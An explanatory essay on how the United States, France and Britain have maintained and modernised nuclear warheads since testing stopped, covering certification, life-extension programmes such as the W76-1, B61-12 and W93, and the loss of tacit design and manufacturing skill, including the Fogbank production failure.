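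The annual certification that President Clinton ordered in 1995 builds on these assessments. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command write letters on the condition of the arsenal, and the secretaries of defence and energy report to the president. The first letters date from 1996. In 2009 all three directors wrote that they did not need nuclear tests to certify the weapons. They also warned that confidence would erode unless the government paid for more inspections, timely repairs and better facilities. Laboratory directors gain from larger budgets, but the 2012 committee examined the inspection programme and shared their worry.

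When a warhead ages too far, the laboratories rebuild it in a life-extension programme. In the most cautious programmes, engineers keep each nuclear part or replace it with a nearly identical one. In others, they may reuse a pit or secondary from another tested weapon, or make parts based on a tested design but with some changes. By 2012 the laboratories had rebuilt the W87 and started on the W76, a submarine warhead. Los Alamos had also made new pits for the W88 and certified them without a nuclear test. Repeating old work could still be hard. It took until 2008 to certify renewed production of Fogbank, a material in the W76 that factories had stopped making in the 1990s.

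### What the Academies' committees found

Two committees of outside experts, many with experience in the weapons programme, reviewed the programme ten years apart. In 2002 the first judged that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without testing if the government spent enough and spent it on the right things. It listed six priorities:

- skilled people in the laboratories and factories
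- more inspection
- the ability to remake nuclear parts
- wider margins in the primaries
- continued development of the non-nuclear parts
- strict control of changes to the original design

The 2002 committee saw supercomputers and giant lasers as useful over the long run and good for attracting scientists, but warned that their cost should not crowd out inspection and manufacturing. It also thought confidence in the arsenal should not depend on whether these machines met their goals. The annual certifications continued even though the NIF laser missed its target date for ignition by about a decade.

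The second committee reported in 2012 that the technical tools were better than the first had expected. In 2002 the first committee had treated changes to the nuclear parts as risky and best avoided. The second considered reusing parts from other weapons, or replacing parts with altered versions of tested designs, to be reasonable options if the laboratories examined each case. The United States ran no nuclear tests in those ten years, so this wider range of options is the clearest sign that knowledge kept growing, though the options still relied on designs the country had tested.

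The 2012 committee argued that only ageing accumulates in warheads year after year, and that rebuilding removes it. Opponents of a ban often spoke of accumulating changes, but factory faults and deliberate alterations are separate problems with separate remedies. The committee's optimism was conditional, because it also found old factories, some dating from the 1950s, and inspection data that fell short of what designers would need.

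Stewardship did not keep the country ready to test, either. A 1993 presidential directive required the ability to test within 24 to 36 months of an order. By 2009 the NNSA was not highly confident that it could meet that deadline for a test with full measurements, and it had received little or no money for test readiness for several years. The Nevada experiments kept some of the necessary skills in use, but others, such as drilling to recover samples after an underground explosion, needed separate support.

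### The case against calculation

Some critics argue that confidence must decline the longer a country goes without testing. Warheads grow older than any that have been tested, small changes accumulate each time they are rebuilt, and the people who remember real tests retire. The National Academy of Sciences' committee answered that the tools had improved faster than the need for them had grown, and that confidence in the arsenal had a better technical basis in 2002 than when testing stopped. It also thought the critics overrated how much tests had contributed to reliability.

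Both sides had argued over the evidence since the 1980s. A 1983 report for the Energy Department by J. W. Rosengren listed weapons with faults that had appeared after they entered service, and concluded that the country might need tests to correct such faults. R. E. Kidder of Livermore reviewed the cases and found that almost all either did not require a test or came from weapons that designers had tested too little during development. The 2002 committee agreed with Kidder and added that all the failures had appeared within three years of a weapon's entering the arsenal, an age today's warheads passed long ago. This is a good reason not to expect the old faults to recur, but it can't settle whether very old warheads will develop new ones, because there were no warheads that old to observe.

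In October 2025, after President Trump called for new tests, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressed the doubt more simply. He said that testing was responsible because you should "know what you have and make sure it operates properly" (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the laboratories, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions and would check the weapons' other parts. Hegseth's argument applies better to new warheads than to old ones. Exploding one warhead of each type would show that those warheads worked, but it would reveal little about the rest, as the inspection arithmetic above shows.

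The hardest doubt to answer is about mistakes that nobody has thought of. Joseph Martz, who joined Los Alamos in the testing era, described nuclear testing to Gibson as "the world's biggest shortcut", because designers could fire a weapon without understanding every detail of it. He was praising the deeper science that has replaced testing. But firing a weapon also reveals errors that everyone's calculations miss, as the first years at NIF did. The committees had good reasons to think such an error unlikely in a warhead that stays close to a tested design and has a wide margin. Still, no American experiment since 1992 has let a primary explode, so none could have proved them wrong.

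## Warheads developed since 1996 without explosive tests

The weapons laboratories have used simulation and small experiments to change nuclear weapons as well as maintain them. Since the test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996, the United States and France have put altered or redesigned weapons into service without exploding the finished versions, and Britain is developing a new warhead, also without explosive tests. In December 2024 GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, counted seven American programmes to modernise nuclear weapons.

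How much each weapon shows about the ban depends on how far it departs from a design its makers tested. The table starts with the smallest departures.

| Weapon | What changed | Test history behind it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76-1 (US) | Rebuilt parts and a new fuze | W76, tested in the 1970s | In service, production finished in 2018 |
| W80-4 (US) | Rebuilt for a new cruise missile | Earlier W80 versions | First unit due by September 2027 |
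| B61-11 (US) | Hardened case that burrows into the ground | Older B61 bombs | In service since 1997 |
| W76-2 (US) | Much lower yield | W76 | In service |
| B61-12 (US) | Guided tail, one bomb in place of several | Older B61 bombs | In service, production finished |
| B61-13 (US) | Higher yield than the B61-12 | Older B61 bombs | In production since May 2025 |
| W87-1 (US) | Modified design with newly made plutonium parts | W87, tested in the 1980s | In development |
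| W93 (US) | New warhead with updated versions of tested parts | Earlier American tests | In development, due in the mid-2030s |
| TNA and TNO (France) | New warheads certified by simulation | The last French tests, 1995–96 | In service since 2009 and 2016 |
| Replacement warhead (Britain) | New warhead in a reentry body shared with the US | British tests up to 1991 | In development |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead (US) | New design | An earlier tested design that never entered service | Ended in 2009 |

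### Rebuilt warheads

The W76 is the most common warhead on American submarine missiles. When the laboratories rebuilt it as the W76-1, they kept the nuclear design and replaced or restored aged parts. They also gave it a new fuze that can adjust the height of the explosion as the warhead falls. Outside analysts think this makes the warhead much more effective against hardened targets such as missile silos, even though the nuclear explosion is the same.

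In August 2026 the NNSA and the Navy completed the first production unit of the Mk4B, a new reentry body for the W76 warhead, according to Jamison (2026), in *NNSA, Navy Complete First W76 Mk4B Production Unit*. A reentry body is the cone that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere. Sandia National Laboratories had checked that the new assembly would still be safe and work properly after exposure to electromagnetic radiation, a check that requires no nuclear explosion.

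The W80-4, a similar case, is a rebuilt cruise-missile warhead for the Air Force's new Long-Range Standoff Weapon, and the NNSA expects the first one in fiscal year 2027 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*). A further version, the W80-5, would go on a cruise missile launched from ships or submarines.

The ban did not hinder this kind of work, and some experts wanted the laboratories to attempt even less. In 1997 Garwin described a policy called custodianship, under which factories would replace nuclear parts on a fixed schedule with copies made to the original specifications, whether or not inspectors had found a fault. He considered it risky to change the design or manufacture of an untestable part and rely on calculation to show that the new part is as good. His example was casting plutonium parts that factories had previously rolled.

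### The same nuclear parts in a different weapon

The B61 is a family of air-dropped nuclear bombs. In the 1990s engineers put the nuclear parts of an existing version into a hardened case that can penetrate the ground before the bomb explodes. A buried explosion sends more of its energy into the earth, so it can destroy a bunker with a lower yield than a surface explosion would need. The result, the B61-11, was the first American weapon with a new military capability to enter service after testing stopped.

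The difficult part was showing that the weapon would survive the impact. Engineers ran about 23,000 computer simulations of its structure under different conditions and checked the results against a few real drops. Nuclear testing would have added little. Even when underground tests were legal, nobody could have dropped a live bomb into the desert and detonated it, because the blast would have thrown radioactive debris into the air.

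The W76-2 is a lower-yield version of the W76 submarine warhead. The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy proposed it to persuade Russia that the United States had no gap in its options. Dodge (2018) notes in *Aged U.S. Nuclear Stockpile and Infrastructure Must Evolve to Address 21st-Century Threats* that it would use an existing warhead type and need no new design. The first unit was completed in early 2019, and the Navy had deployed the warhead by early 2020. Outside analysts assume that only its primary explodes. If so, the laboratories had a good deal of relevant test data, because they had often tested primaries alone while the 150-kiloton limit was in force.

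Engineers built the B61-12 by adding a guided tail to nuclear parts from an older bomb. Dodge explains that it was to replace four earlier versions of the B61. Its largest yield is about 50 kilotons by public estimates, compared with about 360 for the most powerful of the older versions. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a 50-kiloton bomb does as much damage to a target as a 360-kiloton bomb that lands (360 / 50)^(1/3), or about 1.9, times as far away. If the guided tail halves the typical miss distance, it roughly makes up for the lower yield.

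The Pentagon still wanted the higher yield for some targets, so in October 2023 it announced the B61-13, which combines the modern features of the B61-12 with about the yield of the older bomb. The first unit was ready in May 2025, and NNSA calls the bomb one of the most rapidly produced nuclear weapons since the Cold War. In September 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that its Y-12 plant in Tennessee had finished all the sealed containers that hold the secondaries for the programme.

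These weapons changed American military options more than their nuclear parts would suggest. A test ban doesn't limit guidance, fuzes or bomb casings, and the United States used all three to make more effective weapons from explosives it had finished testing decades earlier. Judging the ban only by the number of new nuclear designs would miss this progress.

### Newly made parts from a tested design

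The W87-1 will replace the W78, an ageing warhead on American land-based missiles. It is a modified version of the W87, which designers tested in the 1980s, and its high explosive is much harder to set off by accident than the W78's. In 2013 the government had planned a more ambitious set of interoperable warheads, each suited to both land-based and submarine missiles, but it dropped the first of them in favour of the W87-1, which is for land-based missiles only.

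The W87-1 needs new plutonium pits, which the United States has barely made since 1989. Los Alamos and a planned plant at Savannah River are supposed to make 80 a year together. According to Liang, the NNSA asked Congress for $4.9 billion for pit production and related facilities for fiscal year 2027, up from $3.4 billion the year before. Garwin's warning applies because a new production line may not copy every detail of the old one. The laboratories have to show by inspection and calculation that any differences do not matter.

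The warhead is in development engineering, when engineers work out a detailed design and test its parts together. Sandia National Laboratories reports that the team has revised its schedules and costs to fit the Air Force's work on the new Sentinel missile and its reentry vehicle. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets* describes the missile's long delays and rising costs. An official report in 2023 estimated the future cost of the W87-1 at 15.9 billion dollars, and it may have risen since. Most of the delay and expense therefore seems to come from factories and the missile, not from the lack of a nuclear test.

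### The W93

In 2020 the United States began its first new warhead programme in nearly thirty years. The weapon is called the W93 because it is the 93rd nuclear weapon design the country has considered, according to *Full ahead for the W93* (Spivey, 2025), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine. It will go on submarine missiles in a new reentry body, the Mk7, probably from the mid-2030s.

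Los Alamos is designing the nuclear part of the warhead. The design uses "previously tested nuclear components", in Spivey's words, but updates them with modern manufacturing techniques and advanced materials, so its designers accept some of the risk that Garwin wanted to avoid. Public documents do not show whether the parts come from one old weapon or several, or how much the materials differ from the originals. Joining the primary of one tested weapon to the secondary of another would be a larger step than making a modernised copy, because two stages have only ever been shown to work together in a full explosion.

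In May 2022 the laboratory began studying possible designs, comparing different arrangements and available technologies with what the military wanted and with known constraints (NNSA fact sheet, 2023). It finished the study in March 2025. On 24 September 2026 the Navy announced that the W93 and Mk7 programme had entered engineering and manufacturing development (Seapower Magazine, *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development*, 2026). The Navy now has to complete a design for production and show that factories can make it. The NNSA planned to start its own development engineering on the warhead in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, and asked for 1.1 billion dollars for that year.

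Officials told Congress in April 2024 that the W93 warhead would need no nuclear testing, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Much of the work is on non-nuclear parts. For example, Sandia launched a small research rocket to measure the forces and vibrations a reentry vehicle undergoes during descent, and will use the results to design these parts, according to Exchange Monitor's *Sandia sounding rocket test yields data for W93 warhead development*.

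The W93 doesn't yet show whether a country can field a new warhead without testing it, because nobody has built the finished weapon and the laboratory directors won't have to certify it for years. El Español's *EEUU desarrolla una nueva ojiva nuclear tras 40 años* (2026) reports that the Navy intends the W93 to complement the W76 and W88 instead of replacing them at once, which also gives the Navy a fallback.

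### New warheads in France and Britain

France has gone further than the United States, and its new warheads are already in service. The TNA entered service in 2009, replacing the previous warhead on France's air-launched cruise missile, and France began deploying the TNO on submarine missiles in 2016. The physicist Zia Mian writes in *A step toward what?* (2016) that French weapons officials call the TNA the first warhead in the world whose safety and reliability they demonstrated through simulation and laboratory tests. The TNO is reportedly more reliable than the warhead it replaced and has a longer life.

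That claim comes from the officials who built the warheads, so it deserves some caution. It also leaves out the last French tests, in 1995 and 1996, which the TNA and TNO drew on. France therefore used simulation to get from a tested concept to the weapon that entered service. That is still more than rebuilding an old warhead, and France did it after about a fifth as many tests as the United States had conducted.

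Britain has carried out only 45 tests, including joint ones with the United States. Its government's 2013 Trident Alternatives Review estimated that a new ballistic-missile warhead would take 17 years from design to the first certified unit. That estimate, which Mian quotes, assumed a "relatively well-understood concept" and American help with non-nuclear parts. The programme would use computer models and many implosion experiments without a nuclear yield instead of tests. A new cruise-missile warhead, which could not build on the existing design, would take 24 years. The government said it could go faster only at high risk.

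In February 2020 the British government confirmed that it would replace its current warhead, and 17 years from then would be 2037. Britain will use the same Mk7 reentry body as the W93, and the two programmes share technical work, but the government says it is designing its own nuclear warhead. A small weapons establishment and the need to wait for American parts may explain much of the long schedule. The gap between the 17-year and 24-year estimates is more informative, since it shows how much extra time British officials expected to need if they moved away from a design they knew, though some of that time would go on fitting the warhead to a new missile.

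### The replacement warhead that Congress stopped

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was an American attempt to develop a new warhead before the W93. Congress first funded it in 2004, and its supporters wanted warheads that would be safer, last longer and be easier to make than the Cold War models. Cold War designers had put yield for a given weight ahead of most other goals, which left some weapons with thin performance margins. A heavier or less powerful warhead could have wider margins.

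Critics thought the warheads might bring testing back. Franceschini and Schaper (2006), in *Nuclear Weapons Research and Modernization Without Nuclear Testing*, a study for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, described them as new designs "without any test pedigree". They expected that such warheads might replace the whole tested arsenal within three decades. They doubted that military planners would accept a strategic arsenal made up entirely of untested weapons, and thought the planners would then press for tests.

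In March 2007 the government chose Livermore's proposal over the one from Los Alamos, largely because Livermore's stayed closer to a design that had passed nuclear tests but never entered the arsenal. "Without any test pedigree" was therefore too strong a description of the chosen design. But later that year the JASON scientists, whom the government had also consulted about small tests in the 1990s, reported that certification was not yet assured and would need more experiments and analysis.

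Congress refused to fund the programme at the end of 2007, and President Obama's first budget ended it in 2009. The lack of a test was only one reason. Many members of Congress wanted a new nuclear strategy before they paid for new warheads, and the finding that plutonium pits would last at least 85 years had weakened the case for replacing them. Franceschini and Schaper had also used early results from the same research to argue that the laboratories could concentrate on life extension. The programme is therefore weak evidence of what is technically possible, because politicians stopped it before designers could find out.

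Obama then set a policy of no new warheads and no new military capabilities. His administration allowed life-extension programs to use only nuclear parts based on tested designs. The current Trump administration has reversed those restrictions, according to nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), which reposts a Wall Street Journal article. So for part of the period since 1996, American presidents and Congress forbade some of the work that the test ban was supposed to make difficult.

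### How the predictions compare with the cases

Garwin was right in 1997 that countries could keep their existing weapons reliable. He had less faith in new two-stage warheads, and thought it "most unlikely" that the United States would substitute them for its reliable old ones. He expected this to be even harder for the other nuclear powers. France made that switch within about twelve years, and the United States began designing the W93 in 2020. The French warheads fit the exception he allowed for designs within a country's existing experience, but he seems to have underestimated how much confidence governments would place in such weapons.

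A 2012 National Academies committee thought that experienced nuclear powers were unlikely to deploy new strategic weapons that "fall outside the design range of their nuclear-explosion test experience" without several tests of more than a kiloton. Nothing in the public record contradicts this, but the claim is hard to disprove because any new warhead that enters service without tests can be described as inside the range. The claim would be stronger if the committee had said how large a change in a primary or secondary would put a weapon outside the range.

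The range is also much wider for the United States than for Britain and France. Since the late 1960s, American designers have worked mainly on one general type of weapon, in versions from small battlefield weapons to high-yield warheads, so they know that type very well. Britain and France have fewer past test results to stay close to, so the same ban leaves them less room for new designs.

A more optimistic view is that designers can produce new weapons without nuclear tests if they change old designs very little. To make a small bomb that could dig deeper than the B61-11, for example, they could start with an old nuclear artillery shell of about the right yield, because a shell fired from a gun undergoes roughly the same forces as a penetrating bomb hitting the ground. They would alter the nuclear parts as little as possible and not try to save weight. Then they would check the rest with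 drop tests and implosions of stand-in materials.

The B61-11 and the French warheads support this argument. The B61-11 used existing nuclear parts, so its engineers had to prove only the new case. The argument is less useful for judging whether the resulting weapon would be worth having. Most experts outside the government doubted that a small penetrating bomb could dig deep enough to contain its fallout or destroy a hardened bunker. Dodge, who wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation, granted that a very simple new warhead might not need testing, but thought it would probably not be enough to deter future opponents. The W93 will be a good test of her view, because the Navy is relying on a cautious design for its main deterrent force.

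Mian thinks the treaty might not significantly constrain weapons development in any state. He points to a 2015 law in which Congress required the laboratories to keep practising every step of designing, building and certifying new warheads, and to prepare plans to certify them without nuclear tests. He quotes Rady Ilkaev, the scientific director of a Russian weapons laboratory, who listed the "creation of new types of nuclear warheads" among his country's main activities. He also cites Britain's timetables, the two French warheads and claims by Pakistan.

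Much of this evidence concerns what governments intend. Weapons laboratories have an interest in saying that they can still design weapons, and a law ordering them to practise does not show that they could certify a radically new design. The French warheads are much better evidence, because a government put them on its missiles and relied on them for its deterrent. They show that the ban does not stop a state from fielding a new warhead that stays close to its last tests. They don't show that it could field one far from anything it had tested, and Mian himself writes that established nuclear powers would have "varying degrees of confidence" in new weapons.

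Kimball takes nearly the opposite position in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (December 2025), arguing that a country without nuclear tests "cannot confidently develop more advanced types" of warhead. He later says that new designs are "more difficult, although not impossible", a milder claim that fits the cases better. His organisation campaigns for the treaty, so it has a reason to stress what the ban prevents. The laboratories have a similar reason to emphasise the work they can still do.

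Kimball also reprints a table from the National Academies' 2002 study that lists what countries could achieve with tests of different sizes. With subcritical experiments alone, an experienced country could certify simple, bulky fission weapons and gain limited insights into boosted ones. To develop and fully test new configurations of two-stage warheads, it would need tests above 20 kilotons. If Los Alamos certifies the W93 with a combination of parts that has never been tested in an explosion, the Academies will have overestimated the testing required. If the W93 instead closely copies a tested pair of stages, it will be consistent with the table.

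### How far designers have gone

In all these cases, the ban ended full-scale proof tests but did not stop any of the projects. Engineers rebuilt warheads, gave them new cases and tails, and raised or lowered their yields. For changes of this kind, development moved to computers, drop tests and implosions without a nuclear yield. Much of the gain in military usefulness came from guidance and fuzes.

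Countries have also kept developing designs one step away from a tested weapon, but with more trouble. France fielded two such warheads after a last series of tests. The W93 will take about fifteen years if it arrives on time, and the British warhead about as long or longer, but the United States produced the B61-13 in under two years because its nuclear design was old. Some of the extra time would have been needed even with testing, since new factories and missiles take years to build. The ban probably added to it, because designers need many partial experiments to gather evidence that one successful explosion would once have supplied. The ban also seems to have led them to value wide margins and easy manufacture over the highest yield for a given weight.

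No country is known to have deployed a two-stage warhead well outside its own tested range since 1996. The test ban is a likely reason, because the committees that studied the question expected this result. Other possible reasons are that American policy forbade new warheads for years, the armed services had no pressing need for unusual designs, and performance was already close to its physical limits by the end of the Cold War. Russian and Chinese warheads are too secret for outsiders to rule out exceptions.

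Current American plans could help distinguish between these explanations. The NNSA's 2027 budget request includes $100 million for a "futures program" that appears to cover three new weapons. According to Liang, one is probably a modern bunker-busting bomb, and the other two may be a warhead for a new type of reentry vehicle and a later submarine warhead. In September 2026 the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, wrote in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that its leaders wanted to devise weapons "beyond the program of record" quickly enough to influence rivals. He expects AI running on the laboratories' supercomputers to improve warhead designs. His main example so far, Aires Tide, is a test vehicle that measures flight conditions and contains no new nuclear design. If one of the planned weapons needs a primary or secondary unlike any the United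 States has exploded, the laboratory directors will have to decide whether to certify it from calculation alone or ask for a test.

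## Designs and expertise lost when testing stopped

After 1992, American designers kept adapting warheads they had already tested, but they gave up developing weapons that worked in entirely new ways. Many of the people who had designed and built the old warheads left, and some of what they knew had never been written down.

### Weapons that needed more explosions

The best-known abandoned design is the X-ray laser. It was meant to turn part of the energy of a nuclear explosion into narrow beams of X-rays that could destroy missiles in flight. Livermore worked on it through the 1980s, and it became part of the missile-defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. Designers could not develop it without nuclear tests.

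The laser was in trouble well before the moratorium. In the mid-1980s physicists disputed whether faulty instruments had made the beam look brighter than it was. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, resigned his post in 1985 to protest the optimistic reports Edward Teller had sent to Washington. By the end of the decade missile-defence planners had turned to interceptors without nuclear explosives, and soon afterwards the Soviet Union, whose missiles the laser was meant to stop, broke up. Poor results and changed plans did more to end the project than the ban, though the ban made it very hard to revive.

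The end of testing also dispersed the people who had worked on such projects. Thomas Ramos, a physicist, began at Livermore working on the X-ray laser and later moved to preventing the spread of weapons because testing had ended, according to the American Institute of Physics' summary of his career.

The United States carried out its last peaceful nuclear explosion even earlier, in 1973, after using nuclear charges to release natural gas had proved unpopular with both customers and the public. Here too, the 1996 treaty banned work that the United States had already dropped.

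### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Skills are harder to trace than cancelled projects. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. People learn tacit skills, such as riding a bicycle, through practice, often beside someone who already has them.

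The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, so a country can lose the ability to do it. If design stopped and the old designers taught nobody, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had the drawings. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a gap of about two generations might be enough for the ability to be lost.

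MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprints a study based mainly on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. The interviews covered how designers work and avoided secret details of particular weapons. The designers said that even the best computer codes left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the yield came within 25 percent of it, and sometimes a code gave the right answer for reasons that nobody understood. Designers needed experience to know which results to trust.

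One designer had tried to put this experience into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". New designers learned by working with senior ones, who also reviewed their proposals. The interviewees estimated that a newcomer with a good physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

Factories relied on similar judgment. No specification covered every detail of a part, and workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the factory asked a designer whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon type.

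Many of these designers opposed a test ban, so they had a reason to stress skills that only testing could teach. But the minority who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to claim their codes were enough.

### Countries that tried to copy a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi also examined how nuclear weapons had spread. If documents were enough to build a bomb, a country with a detailed description of a working one should have needed much less time and effort than the inventors did.

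| Country | Start of programme | First test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind |

The Soviet case fits the argument best. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union a diagram and description of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and Soviet scientists decided to copy it. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

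Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Britain hoped to avoid repeating the American work, but those staff knew only the parts of the project they had worked on. Planners in 1944 had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The final British design differed from the American one.

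Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design but still needed several years to master part of it. An American official compared this to having a cookbook but failing to bake the cake on the first try.

The dates in the table don't show how long design alone took, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Some programmes had less money or urgency than the American one, and Britain's competed with other parts of the government for skilled staff. The first tests in all these countries succeeded, which also counts against the argument. Three of the four countries known to have built a hydrogen bomb after the United States took less time than it had to get there from their first test, so tacit skill may matter less for the second stage of a weapon than for the first.

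We can learn only a little from these cases about a country that already has an arsenal. After a long pause, the United States would still have its test records and computer codes, and would know that its weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that knowing a weapon is possible makes it easier to build again. They also noted that people learn some of the same skills by working with nuclear power and conventional explosives.

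*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. On that account, a test ban alone would not make a country forget how to build the weapons, since the American ban left the laboratories open and well funded.

### Three generations at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987 and returned after testing ended. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, he describes how tests had organised the laboratory's social life as well as its science. Younger designers learned the trade by preparing tests, and a successful test raised a designer's standing. One designer told him that perhaps one proposal in twenty got a place on the test schedule, and that he had seen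 men cry when colleagues rejected their ideas.

According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Tests Have Changed, but They Never Really Stopped*, Gusterson recalls that the laboratory heads fought the ban partly because they feared the next generation would not learn the trade. That fear was reasonable, but the laboratories found other ways to train people. Young scientists now learn by comparing stewardship experiments with simulations and defending their conclusions to senior colleagues. Officials at both design laboratories told Gusterson that this builds and checks expert judgment as testing once did. In 1993 a laboratory director offered to keep the arsenal reliable without tests if his colleagues received the same resources as before, and the government provided them.

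Gusterson (2005) compares three generations of nuclear weapons designers. The great breakthroughs came early, roughly in the years of atmospheric testing, and later designers worked on ever finer refinements. He calls this "involution", meaning that a field does increasingly intricate work on smaller problems. It can happen because the large problems run out or because outside limits confine the field. The third generation learned to maintain weapons it could not test. Replacing one epoxy glue in an old weapon could worry a whole design team, and scientists went back to data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades.

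Some older designers doubted that the new training was enough. One told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver, who wrongly believes his judgment is excellent. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people use computers, writes in The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* that she heard the same comparison from senior scientists. These scientists worried that younger colleagues borrowed old codes without understanding them, whereas everyone in their own generation had written a code from scratch.

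When Seymour Sack, a celebrated Livermore designer, was preparing to retire in 2005, colleagues realised that he had never written down much of what he knew. The laboratories responded by recording him and other departing staff on video. Recordings preserve facts and stories but, if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, much less of a designer's judgment.

Turkle found that opinions of simulation did not divide neatly by age. Some older scientists at Livermore came to view it far more favourably after the laboratory began comparing weapons to bridges, which engineers build without testing one first. Some younger scientists at Los Alamos were critical of it, and one said he had learned little from a room that displayed explosions in three dimensions.

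The number of people with this experience was always small. One interviewee in the 1995 study estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about 70. These figures are recollections rather than official counts, and they depend on who qualifies as a designer. Mother Jones' *Bomb Tribe* (1995) likewise reported that only a few dozen people were central to the work in 1987.

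Few of these designers can still be working full time. If designers needed at least five years to become useful, anyone who did so before the last test must have started by about 1987. Someone who started that year at 27 would be 66 in 2026, and someone who started at the same age but had ten years of training before the last test would be about 71.

### A material the factory could not remake

The clearest documented case of lost skill is Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 submarine warhead. The Y-12 plant made Fogbank in the 1980s, and the government needed more when it began refurbishing the warhead in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that Y-12 had kept few records of the production process, that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and that workers had dismantled the production facility except for a small pilot plant.

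NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build a new facility early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime and consider a substitute material. But the facility, the first new factory at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules, leaving NNSA half the time it had planned for relearning the process. NNSA also diverted money from the pilot plant to other warheads. It dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before, although its own review of an earlier project had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

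In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008 instead of September 2007. The trouble cost 69 million dollars:

- 22 million to solve the production problems
- 23 million to develop a substitute
- 24 million to keep the assembly plant staffed while it waited

The total was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the refurbishment to cost. The Navy also had to replace ageing parts in old warheads it had planned to retire sooner.

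GAO blamed management more than lost skill, noting that the factory's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, the arms-control analyst Lewis (2009) also thought NNSA had managed the work badly, and complained that a newspaper had revived the Fogbank story to explain a later delay with a different cause. But better management would mainly have given the factory more time to relearn a process that its predecessors had used.

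The test ban had little to do with losing the ability to make Fogbank, since no treaty stopped anyone from making it. But the ban did make the loss harder to remedy, because Los Alamos could not check a substitute with a nuclear explosion. The Navy strongly preferred the original material because it had a nuclear test record, and in 2000 simulations were too crude to prove that a substitute would behave the same way. By 2007 the simulations had improved enough that Los Alamos expected to certify a substitute by the end of 2009.

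Problems like those with Fogbank also affected other weapons. GAO had earlier found that refurbishing the W87 cost over 300 million dollars more than planned and ran about two years late, partly because the factories had decayed. For the B61 bomb, NNSA tried to develop a substitute for another material it no longer made, but could not produce the substitute. It avoided a long delay largely because it could recover the original material from dismantled bombs and the government cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two thirds.

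### The ban or the end of the Cold War

The United States stopped testing, stopped ordering warheads and lost designers within a few years. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the weapons laboratories, notes that a major plutonium factory closed in 1989, warhead production ended and about a third of the designers had left by 1994. When the testing moratorium began partway through this period, President Bush had already ended work on new designs, which had been the purpose of most tests. Even without a ban, the laboratories would probably have tested much less and trained fewer people.

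The number of designers had already been falling before testing stopped and the Cold War ended. The interviewee who counted about 50 in the late 1980s put the peak at about 80, around 1976, which would mean a drop of more than a third.

The pause in testing from 1958 to 1961 helps separate the effect of stopping tests from the effect of weak demand, because demand for new warheads stayed high. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that as senior people left, those who remained came to trust their calculations too much. A test after the pause showed that designers had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, the boost gas, affected weapons. However, the pause lasted less than three years, and the computer codes of the time were primitive.

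France is a longer-running example, because its designers still had new warheads to finish after their last nuclear test in 1996. Their success suggests that regular orders can preserve much of the expertise without testing, at least while people who remember the tests are still there to teach. According to Gusterson, Russia also kept producing warheads, replacing old ones with copies. If its factories never lost a process as Y-12 lost the one for making Fogbank, that would suggest that the American trouble came from halting production, not from the test ban. Russian factory records are secret, so outsiders can't easily check.

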